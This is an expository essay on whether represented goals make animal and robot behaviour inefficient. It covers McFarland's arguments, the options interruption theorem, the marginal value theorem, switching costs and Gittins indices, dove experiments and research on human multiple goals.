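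Even if represented goals make for an inefficient design, it does not follow that animals lack them. Selection tends to remove bad designs, but a population may be some way from the best arrangement or unable to reach it by small changes. McFarland acknowledged in 1995 that researchers agreed about what optimal behaviour is but not about how animals achieve it. In his 2008 book he concluded that the evidence could not yet settle whether animals, even his own dog, have explicit beliefs. Nicol's (2008) review of the book lists two references, both on how motivation controls learned or goal-directed action. Experiments of that kind bear on whether animals have goals, but they do not show whether a different design would have served the animals better.

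### A thirsty animal and a predator

An invented case shows how a goal could be inefficient. A thirsty animal stands six steps from a pool. Reaching the pool is worth 10 and each step costs 1, so the trip has a net value of 10 − 6 = 4, and the animal decides to go. Before it takes a step, a predator appears, and the danger raises the cost of each step to 2. Going on now yields 10 − (6 × 2) = −2, and giving up yields 0.

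Three agents might face this choice. The *goal-holder* adopted the goal "at the pool" when the trip was worth 4, and it keeps that goal until it arrives. The predator does not change the distance to the pool, so the goal-holder still goes there and gets −2. The *reweigher* has no goal. At every step it compares the value of going on, now −2, with the value of giving up, which is 0, so it stays where it is and gets 0. The *goal-chooser* selects a goal at every step by comparing the states it could aim for. "At the pool" is now worth −2 and "here" is worth 0, so it adopts the goal "here" and also gets 0.

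The results depend on when the predator comes and how long it stays. In the table below, waiting carries no penalty, and each figure is the total for the trip.

| What happens | Goal-holder | Reweigher | Goal-chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predator appears | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A predator appears before the first step and stays | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| A predator appears before the first step and leaves after the time it takes to walk two steps | 2 | 4 | 4 |
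| A predator appears after the third step and stays | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the predator leaves early, the other two agents wait for it to go and then walk to the pool at the normal cost. When the predator appears after the third step, all three agents go on, because the remaining steps cost 6 and the water is still worth 10. The cost of 3 already incurred makes no difference, since they cannot recover it. With these numbers, keeping the goal is harmful only if the predator appears before the first step. With five steps left, going on and giving up are equally good.

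A goal-holder can miss opportunities as well as run into danger. Suppose no predator appears, but a berry bush worth 3 stands one step off the route. Going to the bush and back subtracts 2, so the detour is worth 1. The reweigher takes the detour, but the goal-holder walks past because the berries do not bring it closer to the pool. McFarland drew this contrast in the title of a 1995 chapter, *Opportunity versus goals in robots, animals and people*.

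The example proves that holding a goal *can* be worse, but not that it is much worse on average. If, on one trip in ten, a predator appears before the first step and stays, the goal-holder averages 3.4 a trip and the reweigher 3.6. The reweigher would do worse than the goal-holder if all its checking lowered its average by more than 0.2.

The reweigher is also more complex than it looks. Only the last step brings any water, so a rule that considers just the next moment, such as the squared-deficit rule, would never make the animal set off. The reweigher instead needs a *value function*, which estimates the total future benefit expected from a situation or an action. Here, the value of the starting position is 4 when no predator is in sight and 0 when one is. A table of such values need not describe "at the pool" as a state to reach, but it does contain information about the pool that the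 reweigher uses. By the standard of *On representation, goals and cognition*, the reweigher may therefore represent facts about the pool, though it uses them differently from the goal-holder.

### Reconsidering a goal at every step

Anyone who defends goals as a design faces a dilemma. The goal-holder does badly because it never reconsiders its goal. The goal-chooser reconsiders at every step, but then does exactly what the reweigher does, so having a goal seems to make no difference.

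The goal-chooser is like a walker who chooses a destination again at every street corner. To predict the route, an observer would need to know how much the walker values each destination under each set of conditions. Knowing the walker's current destination would help only as far as the next corner.

An agent can avoid both extremes by reconsidering from time to time, or when something important changes. Whether it should do so depends on how much effort reconsidering takes, which the example does not include.

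The claim that a constantly reconsidered goal adds nothing is also weaker than it appears. The goal-chooser and the reweigher behave alike, but one may do less work to reach its decisions. The goal-chooser needs a value for each destination and a way of getting there. The reweigher, if it relies on a table, needs a value for every place it might be, with and without a predator. If the pool dries up and another forms nearby, the goal-chooser can change one stored position, whereas the reweigher may have to revise its whole table. A goal could therefore make the right action easier to find, even if it doesn't change which action is right. McFarland could accept this and still hold that the goal is inessential, since some other method might find the same action with as little work. But he could no longer argue that goals offer no advantage for selection to favour.

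### The interruption theorem

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh proved a general result about what an agent loses by never reconsidering. Their paper, *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999), is about *reinforcement learning*, the study of agents that learn from numerical rewards. They called an extended course of action, such as "walk to the pool", an *option*. An option consists of the situations in which the agent may start it, a rule for how to act while it lasts, and a condition for ending it. The agent also has a *policy*, here a rule for choosing the next option, and normally carries each option through to its end.

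Now suppose the agent checks at each step whether to continue its present option. Let *Q* be the value of carrying on until the option ends and then following the policy, and let *V* be the value of stopping now and letting the policy choose again. The agent interrupts the option whenever *Q* is less than *V*. Sutton and his co-authors proved that, from any starting situation, such an agent can expect at least as much total reward as one that always finishes its options. It can expect strictly more if there is any chance that it will interrupt an option. For the animal facing the predator, *Q* is −2 and *V* is 0, so by this rule it gives up the walk.

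The proof changes the agent's behaviour one option at a time. Suppose first that the agent is willing to interrupt only its current option and will finish every later one. Unless it interrupts, it behaves as it would have anyway and loses nothing. When it interrupts, it exchanges a future worth *Q* for one worth *V*, which is greater. So being willing to interrupt one option is never worse than being unwilling to interrupt any. The same reasoning applies to the next option, and so on for any number of options. In the standard version of the problem, later rewards count for less and less, so what happens after a very large number of options cannot reverse the result. An agent willing to interrupt all its options therefore does at least as well as one that never interrupts.

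Letting an agent interrupt an option can improve its performance substantially. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to cross an area using options that each led to a landmark. It took 600 steps when it went all the way to each landmark before choosing the next, and 474 when it could interrupt an option and cut the corners. In another, a plane had to observe several sites under changing cloud and return to base before running out of fuel. It did better when it re-evaluated its destination during the flight than when it always flew on to the site it had chosen.

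The theorem supports the claim that never reconsidering a goal can be costly, but only on certain assumptions:

- The agent's description of its situation includes everything that affects what will happen next. An animal that cannot see the predator has no reason to stop.
- A single number measures all rewards and costs, so that water and danger are comparable.
- The agent's figures for *Q* and *V* are correct.
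- Checking costs nothing, and the figures already include any cost of switching.

The assumption of correct figures matters a great deal in practice. Suppose the animal sometimes mistakes a branch for a predator just before its first step. A reweigher that treats every alarm as real gives up a trip worth 4 when the alarm is false and avoids a loss of 2 when it is true. The goal-holder then does better on average if false alarms are more than half as common as true ones. A more careful reweigher would avoid this by considering how reliable the alarm is. If the predator is real with probability *p*, each step costs 1 + *p* on average, and going on is worth 10 − 6(1 + *p*), or 4 − 6*p*. The animal should go on unless *p* is more than two-thirds. McFarland could reasonably say that a good design weighs the reliability of a cue, but the animal would still need a fairly accurate estimate of *p*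 to benefit.

The theorem is compatible with goals being useful to an agent that reconsiders them. An agent that interrupts its options still chooses among them, follows their rules for acting and uses them to calculate *V*. Sutton and his co-authors were interested in options partly because an agent can plan with them much faster than with single steps. In the landmark example, the agent kept its landmarks and gave up only the requirement to reach each one.

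### Must a goal shut out everything else?

Goal-directed agents don't necessarily have the goal-holder's problem, because an agent can represent a goal and still let other factors have an effect. An agent can also shut out other factors without representing a goal.

McFarland's type-I sheepdog robot, which always keeps the flock together, shows that an agent can disregard other factors without being guided by a goal. In the extract published by Oxford University Press, he describes it as an automaton that makes all its manoeuvres automatically. His description doesn't require the robot to represent a gathered flock, yet keeping the flock together takes priority over its handler's orders to speed up. An engineer could build the same overriding priority into a robot with or without a represented goal.

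At each moment, the goal-chooser steers towards a state it represents, so it is goal-directed in the strict sense. Its control is also holistic, because every relevant factor can affect which state it represents as its goal. A household thermostat and the person who sets it work together in a similar way. The thermostat responds only to temperature, but the householder can turn down the dial when the price of fuel goes up, so the combined system has a represented goal that depends on cost.

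An agent does not have to compare all its goals at every step. It could adopt the goal "at the pool" after weighing the alternatives, then give it up if the remaining cost rises above 10. When the predator appears, the remaining cost rises from 6 to 12 and the agent stops, so it gets the same result as the reweigher by checking one running total. *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* gives a more positive reason for having goals. It argues that, from the animal's point of view, the basic problems are which contexts to seek out and which stimuli to respond to in order to achieve a goal such as survival or reproduction. It says that to solve these problems an animal has to predict the future, not just respond to whatever is in front of it.

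McFarland could answer that cost limits only patch the goal-holder's faults. A limit of 10 is correct while the water is worth 10. If rain relieves half the animal's thirst, the water may be worth only 5, and the limit has to change. The limit also does nothing about the berry bush, so the agent needs another rule for opportunities. Each rule makes the choice depend on another factor, and an agent with enough rules would in effect be a reweigher. He could add that such an agent decides by comparing costs, and that the goal only serves to carry out the decision.

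This answer is persuasive about where the good decisions come from. But it does not show that the goal has no role, because an agent that has decided to go to the pool must still find its way there, and a stored position can guide it. Nor does it show that the goal makes the agent worse. McFarland could avoid the difficulty by defining goal-directed control more narrowly, as control *only* by the gap between present and goal state. The premise that a goal shuts out other factors would then be true by definition, and his argument would be sound against the goal-holder, given its other assumptions. But it would not apply to agents that choose and drop their goals by weighing trade-offs, which are the agents most defenders of goals would want to build.

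Even without a logical connection, McFarland would have a good case if someone found that represented goals do in fact make animals or robots less responsive to danger. A researcher could test this by looking inside the agent while it acts, and a method that Forbes and Beer describe might help. Their simulated agent must balance consuming resources against avoiding predation, and they analyse its behaviour together with recordings of its neural activity. In such an agent, one could vary the danger while the agent was on its way to food and see whether the danger still affected what it chose to do next.

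### Reviews of the two books

Reviewers of McFarland's books mostly sympathised with weighing costs and benefits, but were more critical of how he developed the idea. Times Higher Education's review of *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008) describes his approach as a mixture of behaviourism and economics, and judges it a surprisingly defensible account of how a successful animal or robot keeps doing the right thing. Its complaints are about other parts of the book. McFarland works through a long series of philosophical positions before reaching his main subject, apparently without much enjoyment, and rejects most of them. He then ends abruptly by suggesting that people's reluctance to credit robots with minds will fade as they come to see robots as "us" instead of "them", and leaves the reader to work out the implications.

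Benedict St Johnston, a robotics researcher at Edinburgh, was harsher about the book with Bösser in his Times Higher Education review, *Tin men in pinnies* (1995). He accepted that a robot with many simple skills has to keep reassessing the costs and benefits of each activity rather than allot each a fixed time, but he found little in the book to help anyone build such a robot. Its main example is a house-cleaning robot that divides its time between washing and putting away dishes, cleaning floors and windows, and recharging its battery. An agent can weigh only the factors it can detect, and the book left most of the problem of detection to others. To judge whether to wash up, for example, the robot has to count the dirty plates, and computer vision in 1995 could not reliably tell a plate from anything else in a kitchen. St Johnston thought the design would be more convincing if the robot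 could also assess the cost of getting lost, or of trying to wash a paper plate.

St Johnston also objected that McFarland and Bösser's "goal function", which combined the robot's separate measures of value, was complicated and slow to compute even with four activities. Despite its name, this function ranks all the agent's possible states and activities and does not single out one state to reach. McFarland and Bösser accepted that the number of candidate activities at any one time had to be small, and proposed a review procedure to reduce it, but St Johnston complained that they never explained how the procedure could work. This gap matters to the case against goals because adopting a goal is one way to reduce the candidates. An agent on its way to the pool can leave most other activities out of its calculations. *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* similarly argues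 that, for complex agents, staying fully responsive at all times may add more complexity than it is worth.

St Johnston also thought that the examples from animal behaviour contributed very little to robotics, and that the comparison between evolution and a competitive market was unproductive. The book described the behaviour of only one real robot, on its last page, to illustrate *emergent functionality*, a useful result that several simple behaviours produce together but none would produce alone. For example, a robot that veers towards a wall when it is far away and veers off when it is close will follow the wall. St Johnston doubted that such a result would fit easily into the book's theory. A robot that chooses between activities by their consequences has to assign a value to each one, and it is hard to see how it could do that when the benefit comes only from the combination.

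## When should an agent stop one task and start another?

An agent with many needs has to decide when to leave an activity as well as which one to choose. An agent that represents a goal can stop when it reaches that goal, but the last part of a task often takes far longer than the first, and the agent could spend that time on something else. Switching too readily is also wasteful if each switch takes time or energy. Biologists who study foraging have calculated the best compromise exactly for some simple cases.

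### Leaving before the food is gone

Many animals feed in patches, such as berry bushes, with nothing to eat in between. As an animal eats, the remaining food in the patch becomes harder to find, so the animal gains food more slowly. In 1976, the ecologist Eric Charnov showed that an animal gets the most food in the long run if it leaves each patch when its current rate of gain there falls to the best average rate it can achieve across the whole habitat, counting travel time. This result is called the *marginal value theorem*.

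Take a patch with *G* items of food, where an animal that stays *t* minutes eats *Gt*/(*t* + *h*) of them. The constant *h* is the time it takes to eat half the food. The next patch is just like this one and *T* minutes away, so a full cycle of feeding and travelling lasts *t* + *T* minutes. The long-run rate of gain is

*R* = *Gt* / [(*t* + *h*)(*t* + *T*)]

This rate is highest when (*t* + *h*)(*t* + *T*)/*t* is lowest. That expression expands to *t* + *h* + *T* + *hT*/*t*. Since *h* and *T* are fixed, the animal has to minimise *t* + *hT*/*t*. A longer stay raises the first term and lowers the second, and the two changes cancel when *t*² = *hT*, so the best stay is the square root of *hT*.

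If *h* is 4 minutes and *T* is 9 minutes, the best stay is 6 minutes. By then the animal has eaten 60 per cent of the food, and it leaves the rest. The table gives the results for four lengths of stay in patches of 100 items.

| Length of stay (minutes) | Items eaten | Rate at the moment of leaving (items per minute) | Long-run rate (items per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 60 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
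| 12 | 75 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 36 | 90 | 0.25 | 2.0 |

After 6 minutes, another minute in the patch would bring the animal slightly fewer than 4 items, while travelling and feeding bring an average of 4 per minute. Those 4 items are the *opportunity cost* of staying another minute, meaning the value of the best alternative the animal gives up. The animal should stay only while it gains more than 4 items per minute.

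"Finish the patch" is a poor goal here. On this gain curve the patch never quite empties, and an animal that always stayed until it had eaten 90 per cent of the food would halve its long-run intake. A lower target, such as "60 per cent eaten", doesn't solve the problem, because the best time to leave depends on conditions outside the patch. If the next patch were 1 minute away, the animal should leave after 2 minutes, with two-thirds of the food uneaten. If it were 36 minutes away, the animal should stay for 12 minutes, until only a quarter of the food remains.

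Patches also differ in how many items they hold. In a varied habitat with an average of 4 items a minute, the animal should leave each patch when its rate there falls to 4. It should spend about 10 minutes in a patch of 200 items, leaving 28 per cent of them behind, and 1 minute in a patch of 25, leaving 80 per cent. It should ignore patches of 16 items or fewer, where its rate would never exceed 4.

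This supports McFarland's view that steering by a fixed end state can be inefficient. The animal still needs an estimate of the habitat's average, but that is information about the world, not a description of a state to reach. If the animal's goal were to bring its rate down to 4, as a defender of goals could say, it would have to revise that goal whenever the habitat changed, as the goal-chooser did when the predator appeared.

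Some birds behave much as the theorem predicts. In a field experiment published in 1984, Alejandro Kacelnik trained parent starlings to collect mealworms for their young from a dispenser, and varied the travel time by changing the distance between the dispenser and the nest. The theorem accurately predicted how the average amount of food the birds took per visit depended on travel time. In a later laboratory version, starlings had to fly between two perches a certain number of times before they could reach the feeder, and these flights stood in for the journey. The theorem again predicted the relationship well.

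In many other species, the theorem predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. Animals generally prefer richer patches and stay longer when travel takes longer, but they often stay longer than the calculated optimum. One possible reason is that they don't know how rich a patch is until they have searched it. Finding an item quickly suggests that the patch is rich, which is a reason to stay, but it also leaves one fewer item to find. Another is that an animal in an uncertain habitat does better by reliably getting enough food than by aiming for the highest average intake.

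The basic theorem leaves out danger. In 1988, the ecologist Joel Brown proposed a more general rule, that an animal should leave a patch when its rate of gain no longer makes up for the combined energy use, predation risk and missed opportunities elsewhere. Under this rule, an animal has reason to leave early if an owl is near its patch, and to stay if the owl is on the route to the next one. Brown's rule makes the decision to leave depend on the whole trade-off that McFarland wanted.

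### Dithering between two needs

Travel time has a similar effect when an animal alternates between different needs. The moment-by-moment rule produces very short bouts, which do no harm if switching takes no time or energy. But if food and water are some distance apart, the walk between them is a *switching cost*, and an animal that follows the rule may spend most of its time walking. Switching so often that these costs use up the gains is called *dithering*.

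For example, a rat standing at its food has a food deficit of 10 and a water deficit of 9. Eating or drinking lowers the corresponding deficit by 2 per minute, and walking between food and water takes 2 minutes. For simplicity, neither deficit grows over time. The table compares a rat that always attends to its larger deficit with one that switches only when the other deficit exceeds the current one by more than 3. Each cell gives the food deficit, then the water deficit.

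| Minutes elapsed | Always serves the larger need | Margin of 3 for the current activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 9, starts eating | 10 and 9, starts eating |
| 1 | 8 and 9, leaves for the water | 8 and 9, goes on eating |
| 4 | 8 and 7, leaves for the food | 4 and 9, on its way to the water |
| 7 | 6 and 7, leaves for the water | 4 and 5, goes on drinking |
| 10 | 6 and 5, leaves for the food | 4 and 0, leaves for the food |
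| 14 | 4 and 5, on its way to the water | 0 and 0, finished |

The rat without a margin spends 9 of the 14 minutes walking, because one minute of eating or drinking makes its other need the greater one. The rat with the margin walks for 4 minutes and removes both deficits.

Larger and smaller margins each have a disadvantage. With a margin of 8, the rat would eat until it had no hunger left, walk to the water once and finish in under 12 minutes. But if an owl drove it into its burrow at minute 7, it would still have a water deficit of 9, and its penalty under the squared-deficit measure would be 81, compared with 41 for the rat with a margin of 3. With a margin of 10, it would never go to the water, since its thirst could not exceed its hunger by that much.

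If nothing interrupts the rat, its best plan is therefore to finish meeting one need before starting on the other. Finishing was a bad plan in the berry patch because the rate of gain kept falling there, but here each minute of drinking is as productive as the last. Whether an agent should finish a task before switching depends on how gains change during the task, how long the journey takes and how likely an interruption is.

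A margin makes the rat persist without making it ignore anything. If the midday heat added 6 to its thirst while it was eating, the rat would leave for the water almost immediately, but a rat with the fixed goal "no hunger" would not. The margin is also consistent with the interruption theorem, which assumes that the agent's estimates already include any loss from switching.

### What produces persistence?

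An animal does not need to calculate a margin. In 1985, Houston and Brian Sumida proposed that performing an activity temporarily strengthens the tendency to continue it, which is a form of *positive feedback*. In their model, the tendency to eat is the food deficit plus a boost, and the boost *f* changes at the rate

β × (rate at which eating lowers the deficit) − α × *f*

Here β controls how strongly eating feeds back on itself, and α how quickly the boost fades. While the rat eats at a steady rate, the boost grows until the two terms are equal. If eating lowers the deficit by 1 a minute, β is 2 and α is 0.5, the boost rises towards 4. At first the boost grows faster than the deficit falls, so the rat's tendency to eat increases for a while after it starts eating.

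With a food deficit of 10 and a water deficit of 9, this rat would eat for about 4.5 minutes before its thirst exceeded its boosted hunger, compared with 1 minute without the boost. Once it leaves the food, the boost halves every 1.4 minutes. By the end of a two-minute walk to the water, its tendency to eat has dropped from 9 to less than 7, so it does not turn back halfway.

Marshall and colleagues added *cross-inhibition* to this model, so that each motivation also suppresses the other. They scored a simulated animal by its remaining deficits when something interrupted it, and varied both the travel time and the chance of interruption over a tenfold range. In every case, the best settings had cross-inhibition stronger than the natural decay of each motivation. When cross-inhibition is this strong, one motivation tends to go high and the other low, which keeps the animal from switching.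 With positive feedback alone, the animal switched regularly and often.

The improvement is modest. All the settings in the favourable region came within 3 per cent of the best one found, while the best and worst settings tried differed by a little over 12 per cent on average. The exact best values changed unpredictably with travel time and interruption rate. This suggests that, for an evolving animal, having the right kind of mechanism matters more than tuning it precisely. But the comparison covers only different settings of one mechanism, and Marshall and colleagues did not work out the best possible strategy for their simulated animal.

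Persistence can also come from sensing how near each reward is. In *The Society of Mind*, the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky described a hungry and thirsty animal that finds food only in the north and water only in the south. It walks north and eats a little, but soon its thirst is stronger than its hunger, so it heads south and is starving again before it arrives. In *Related work*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, the computer scientist Humphrys agrees with another researcher, Sahota, that the animal's mistake is to act on the urgency of its needs without considering what its present situation offers. He argues that the animal doesn't need a timer to enforce a minimum time for each activity, though that would be one remedy.

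Humphrys's design has a separate module for each need, and the modules compete for control of the body. The strength of a module's claim is the future reward predicted if it gets control now, minus the reward predicted if it has to wait. If each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth, water within reach is worth 1 now and 0.9 one step later, so the claim is 0.1. Water 20 steps away is worth about 0.12 now and 0.11 after a step's delay, so the claim is only about 0.012. An animal standing beside food would leave for that water only if drinking were worth about eight times as much as eating. It therefore keeps eating until it is almost full, unless it sees water nearby.

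The animal also becomes less likely to turn back as it approaches the water, because the claim of thirst grows with every step. Humphrys points out that this is also positive feedback, but it comes from the animal's changing situation rather than the time it has spent on an activity. The advantage of his explanation is that persistence adjusts to distance, while Houston and Sumida's boost is the same whether the water is one step away or a hundred. Its weakness is that a module's claim is calculated as if the module will be obeyed at the next step. An animal that walks a long way to water will be away from its food for much longer than one step, and will then have to walk back.

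### Choosing among independent tasks

An agent with many tasks would benefit from a rule that let it score each one separately and do the one with the highest score. In 1974, John Gittins and D. M. Jones proved that such a rule exists for a large class of problems, usually called *bandit problems* after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In these problems, the agent works on one task at a time. Working on a task gives a reward that depends on the task's current state, and may change that state. The other tasks stay as the agent left them. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a fixed proportion.

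The score is called the *Gittins index*. If the agent could permanently give up a task at any step in return for a fixed payment, the task's index would be the smallest payment that made giving up immediately as good as continuing. Gittins and Jones proved that always choosing the task with the highest index is the best strategy. This greatly reduces the calculation needed, because the agent can work out each task's index without considering the others.

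The index includes the value of what the agent may learn. On the farm, a rat might get 0.7 of a meal every night in the barn. There is a 20 per cent chance that a shed it has never visited has a full meal every night, and an 80 per cent chance that the shed never has any food. If each night's delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth, staying in the barn forever is worth 7 meals. Trying the shed for one night and returning to the barn if it is empty is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7), or 7.04 meals. The rat should therefore try the shed, even though it expects only 0.2 of a meal there on the first night. The shed's index, expressed as a steady nightly income, is about 0.71 of a meal, compared with 0.7 for the barn.

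These calculations assume that an agent loses nothing by switching tasks. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, asked whether a similar index could still give the best strategy when switching reduces the agent's reward. They allowed the index to depend on whether the agent is already doing the task, since a task in progress is more attractive than an identical one that the agent would have to switch to. Even so, they proved that no such index is optimal in every case.

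If the rat uses half a meal's worth of energy each way between the barn and the shed, it should try the shed only if the barn provides less than about 0.41 of a meal a night. If it uses that energy only on the way to the shed, the threshold rises to about 0.54. Only the energy needed to return to the barn differs between the two cases, so a score based only on the shed cannot give the right answer in both.

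Banks and Sundaram showed that the problem remains even if every move costs the same. The cost of returning to a task matters to an agent that is about to leave it, but only if the agent might want to return. Whether it might depends on the other tasks, and an index for one task has to be calculated without considering the others.

In the counterexample, each switch between tasks carries a penalty of 0.5, and each step of delay halves a reward's value. The current task has a 3 in 17 chance of giving a reward of 1 at every step, and the alternative has a 27 in 50 chance. Any index that gives the right answers in simpler problems must score the current task at 0.300 and the alternative at 0.302, so an agent that follows the index would switch immediately. But trying the current task once more first is worth 0.592, compared with 0.580 for switching immediately, because the agent may find that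 it never needs to switch.

Simple rules can still do well despite this result. In this counterexample the agent loses about 2 per cent by following the index. When all the tasks give constant, known rewards, a simple rule is exactly right. Banks and Sundaram's calculation for that case favours the current task by a margin equal to the switching cost multiplied by the proportion that a reward loses with each step of delay. For the rat that would be 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05 of a meal a night, which spreads the switching cost over all future nights. The dithering rat needed a similar kind of margin. Simple rules can fall short when the agent may learn something that makes it want to switch back.

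The problem also depends on the agent having to pay each time it returns to an option. Banks and Sundaram note that in 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman found an optimal index for a closely related case, in which the agent pays only the first time it tries an option.

Finding the best strategy is hard when an agent incurs a penalty each time it returns to a task. Glazebrook and Minty (2009), in *A Generalized Gittins Index*, call this problem "famously intractable". One partial solution gives each task two scores, one for continuing it and one for switching to it. According to *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits*, these scores identify some features of the best strategy but not all of them. The original method of computing the two scores together took eight times as much arithmetic as computing the ordinary index.

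Real needs change while the agent is doing something else, which breaks another of the theorem's assumptions. A rat, for example, gets thirstier while it eats. Similarly, in some experiments on pigeons and rats, the longer an animal has been away from one source of reward, the more likely it is to find a reward there when it returns. Marshall and colleagues point out that the best switching rate in those experiments falls as switching takes longer, and that real animals follow the same trend. They warn that a common trend need not imply a common mechanism, since the animal switches because the other source has become richer, not because the present one is running out.

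The mathematics has mixed implications for the dispute about goals. It supports McFarland's view that the right choice can depend on the whole situation, including what it would take for the agent to return to its current task after leaving it. It also implies that an agent cannot always find that choice by scoring its options one at a time. A real animal probably has to rely on an approximation, and only experiments can show which one.

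### Hungry and thirsty doves

McFarland studied switching in Barbary doves, which he could make hungry, thirsty or both. He distinguished three ways a dove might change from eating to drinking. In *competition*, the tendency to drink grows relative to the tendency to eat until the dove switches. In *disinhibition*, eating stops or weakens independently of the tendency to drink, and drinking begins because eating no longer suppresses it. In *time-sharing*, the stronger activity repeatedly pauses for a limited period and then resumes, so it controls when the weaker activity begins and how long it lasts.

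An experimenter can tell these apart by changing the strength of the weaker need. If a dove is mainly hungry and switches by competition, making it thirstier should make it start drinking sooner. If it switches by disinhibition, extra thirst should have little effect on the timing, because the switch depends on what happens to eating. McFarland and A. B. L'Angellier reported disinhibition in 1966, in doves that drank as they were becoming full from eating.

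In 1973, McFarland and I. H. Lloyd extended the idea to time-sharing between feeding and drinking. Researchers later applied it to courtship in sticklebacks and to the interaction of hunger and sex in male rats. Time-sharing would let an animal attend to less urgent needs without waiting for the main one to disappear. A dove that was always a little hungrier than thirsty could still drink, and a feeding bird could look up to check for hawks before it had any particular reason to expect one.

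In several experiments, including McFarland and Lloyd's, animals deprived of both food and water ate before they drank. Marshall and colleagues suggest this may be because many foods contain water, so eating helps with both needs. That explanation is less convincing for animals living on dry food. Alternatively, the animals may give hunger more weight than an equal degree of thirst.

Humphrys objects to time-sharing as an explanation because an apparent timer may just be a change in the animal's internal state. As a dove eats, it gets less hungry, until drinking becomes the better choice. To an observer, the dove could seem to have set aside a certain time for eating. Humphrys also agrees with Toby Tyrrell, who wrote a thesis on action selection, that an agent should switch activities for a reason. An animal that switched only because time had passed might start something useless in its current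 situation.

Evidence that extra thirst doesn't change when a dove starts drinking is also weaker than it seems. Suppose a dove's tendency to eat drops suddenly from 12 to 2 when its crop is full. Doves with tendencies to drink of 5 and 8 would both start drinking at that moment, even though each simply did whatever it had the stronger tendency to do. Extra thirst would have brought the first drink forward only if the tendency to drink had exceeded 12, or if the tendency to eat had fallen gradually.

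Experimenters can also interrupt an animal and observe what it does afterwards, which might show whether it remembers which activity was dominant. But Houston and Sumida concluded that both their model and A. R. Ludlow's older inhibition model could explain which behaviour follows an interruption of variable length. Neither model requires one activity to control how much time the animal spends on another.

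Humphrys's own explanation also depends on the assumption that an activity generally becomes less urgent after a long time in control, or that neglected activities become more urgent. He thinks this assumes little, and it is plausible for eating and drinking. It is less plausible for an activity that remains equally rewarding however long it lasts, and he accepts that the demand for timers seems to arise in such cases. In his example of an animal that both feeds and cleans itself, cleaning wins control only when the animal is very dirty and not hungry. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the dirt does in the meantime.

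In 1978, Sue Larkin and McFarland studied the time and energy that switching between activities takes. According to Marshall and colleagues, this is one of several experiments in which animals made longer visits and switched less often when resources were farther apart. There is similar evidence from grasshoppers, locusts and laboratory rabbits. Animals that chose only by the size of each deficit would not behave this way, because distance does not affect how hungry or thirsty they are when they decide. But the finding is equally consistent with animals explicitly estimating the time and energy a journey takes and with their using a switching margin that changes with experience.

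Doves also provide some support for the model that combines positive feedback with cross-inhibition. The model predicts irregular bouts of activity that sometimes get longer over time. Marshall and colleagues found qualitatively similar patterns in some earlier records of feeding and drinking by Barbary doves, though the experimenters had interrupted those birds on a different schedule from the one in the model.

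### People with several goals

Most people can say what their goals are, so research on how they manage several at once can show whether having explicit goals prevents trade-offs. *Multiple goals* (Unsworth, Yeo and Beck, 2014) reviews work in fields from sports psychology to management. It describes a person's goals as a rough hierarchy, with daily tasks at the bottom, longer projects above them, and identities and values at the top. Goals can help or hinder each other. A person who activates conflicting goals and does not resolve the conflict usually has more stress or less success in reaching them.

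People sometimes resolve a conflict between goals without choosing one over the other. They may combine the two goals, treat one as part of the other, or find a single task that serves both. For example, someone who wants to get to work and get fit can cycle there. Research in the review found that people can avoid conflict this way only if a suitable task exists. If none does, they have to give one goal priority.

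The review found that people are more likely to choose tasks that serve several of their higher goals at once. This suggests that a goal doesn't exclude every consideration except its own attainment. The person who cycles to work lets a second goal affect how they pursue the first, just as the trade-off between water and berries affected the reweigher's route to the pool. People's choices also depend on their feelings, how far they are from each goal, and how likely they think they are to reach it.

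The effect of distance from a goal can change as a deadline approaches. In a 2007 experiment, Aaron Schmidt and Richard DeShon had people divide their time between two tasks with a deadline. At first people tended to favour the task on which they were further behind, much like an animal serving its larger deficit. Closer to the deadline, they tended to favour the task on which they were closer to success. This makes sense if falling just short of a goal is worth little, because time spent on a task they can't finish in time is then mostly wasted. A squared-deficit penalty would not produce this reversal, because it gives the larger shortfall more weight right up to the end.

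Having several explicit goals can also cause problems. Planning when and how to act usually helps people reach a single goal. But Unsworth and colleagues cite research by Amy Dalton and Stephen Spiller (2012) in which planning did not help people with several goals, because it made them notice how hard it would be to manage them all and so made them less committed. Once a person has given one goal priority, they may also *shield* it by suppressing thoughts of competing goals. Shielding resembles the single-mindedness that McFarland criticised, but it comes after the person has compared their goals.

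Unsworth and colleagues' review found no research that directly measured how useful people thought one goal was for achieving others. Researchers had used indirect measures, such as the number of goals a task served. Experiments had identified links between tasks and projects, but the evidence for links with identities and values came from correlations and theory. The review therefore gives stronger evidence that people trade off explicit goals than that they do so on a single scale.

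### Markers that start and stop an action

The marginal value theorem gives the right moment to leave a patch, but that moment depends on the animal's long-run rate of gain, which the animal cannot see. It therefore needs a sign of when to leave. Hill and colleagues propose that goal-directed actions in general start and stop in response to *markers* for goals and circumstances rather than the goals and circumstances themselves.

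Hill and colleagues' main example is blood clotting. An injured animal needs its blood to clot at the wound and not elsewhere. The platelets that start the process respond to a short sequence of amino acids, abbreviated GPO, rather than to the injury itself. GPO is a reliable marker of injury because it occurs in collagen, a protein that blood normally touches only when a vessel is damaged. Hill and colleagues stress that a goal-directed action has to meet the standard of occurring when the organism needs it and not at other times.

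A foraging bird could use the time since it last found food as a marker for when to leave a patch. If its habitat yields an average of 4 items a minute, the average gap between finds is 15 seconds, so the bird might leave after a somewhat longer gap. It would sometimes leave a good patch after bad luck, or stay too long in a poor one after a lucky find. Markers can also solve the problem of delay in drinking, because signals from the mouth and gut let an animal stop before the water reaches its blood.

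Hill and colleagues argue that biological mistakes and mimicry depend on markers. If an animal responded directly to the condition that matters, nothing could imitate that condition. A reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick because the chick's open beak and calls imitate the signs of a hungry brood. Some markers are genetically determined, while others gain their significance through associative learning, which lets an animal adjust its actions when its surroundings change.

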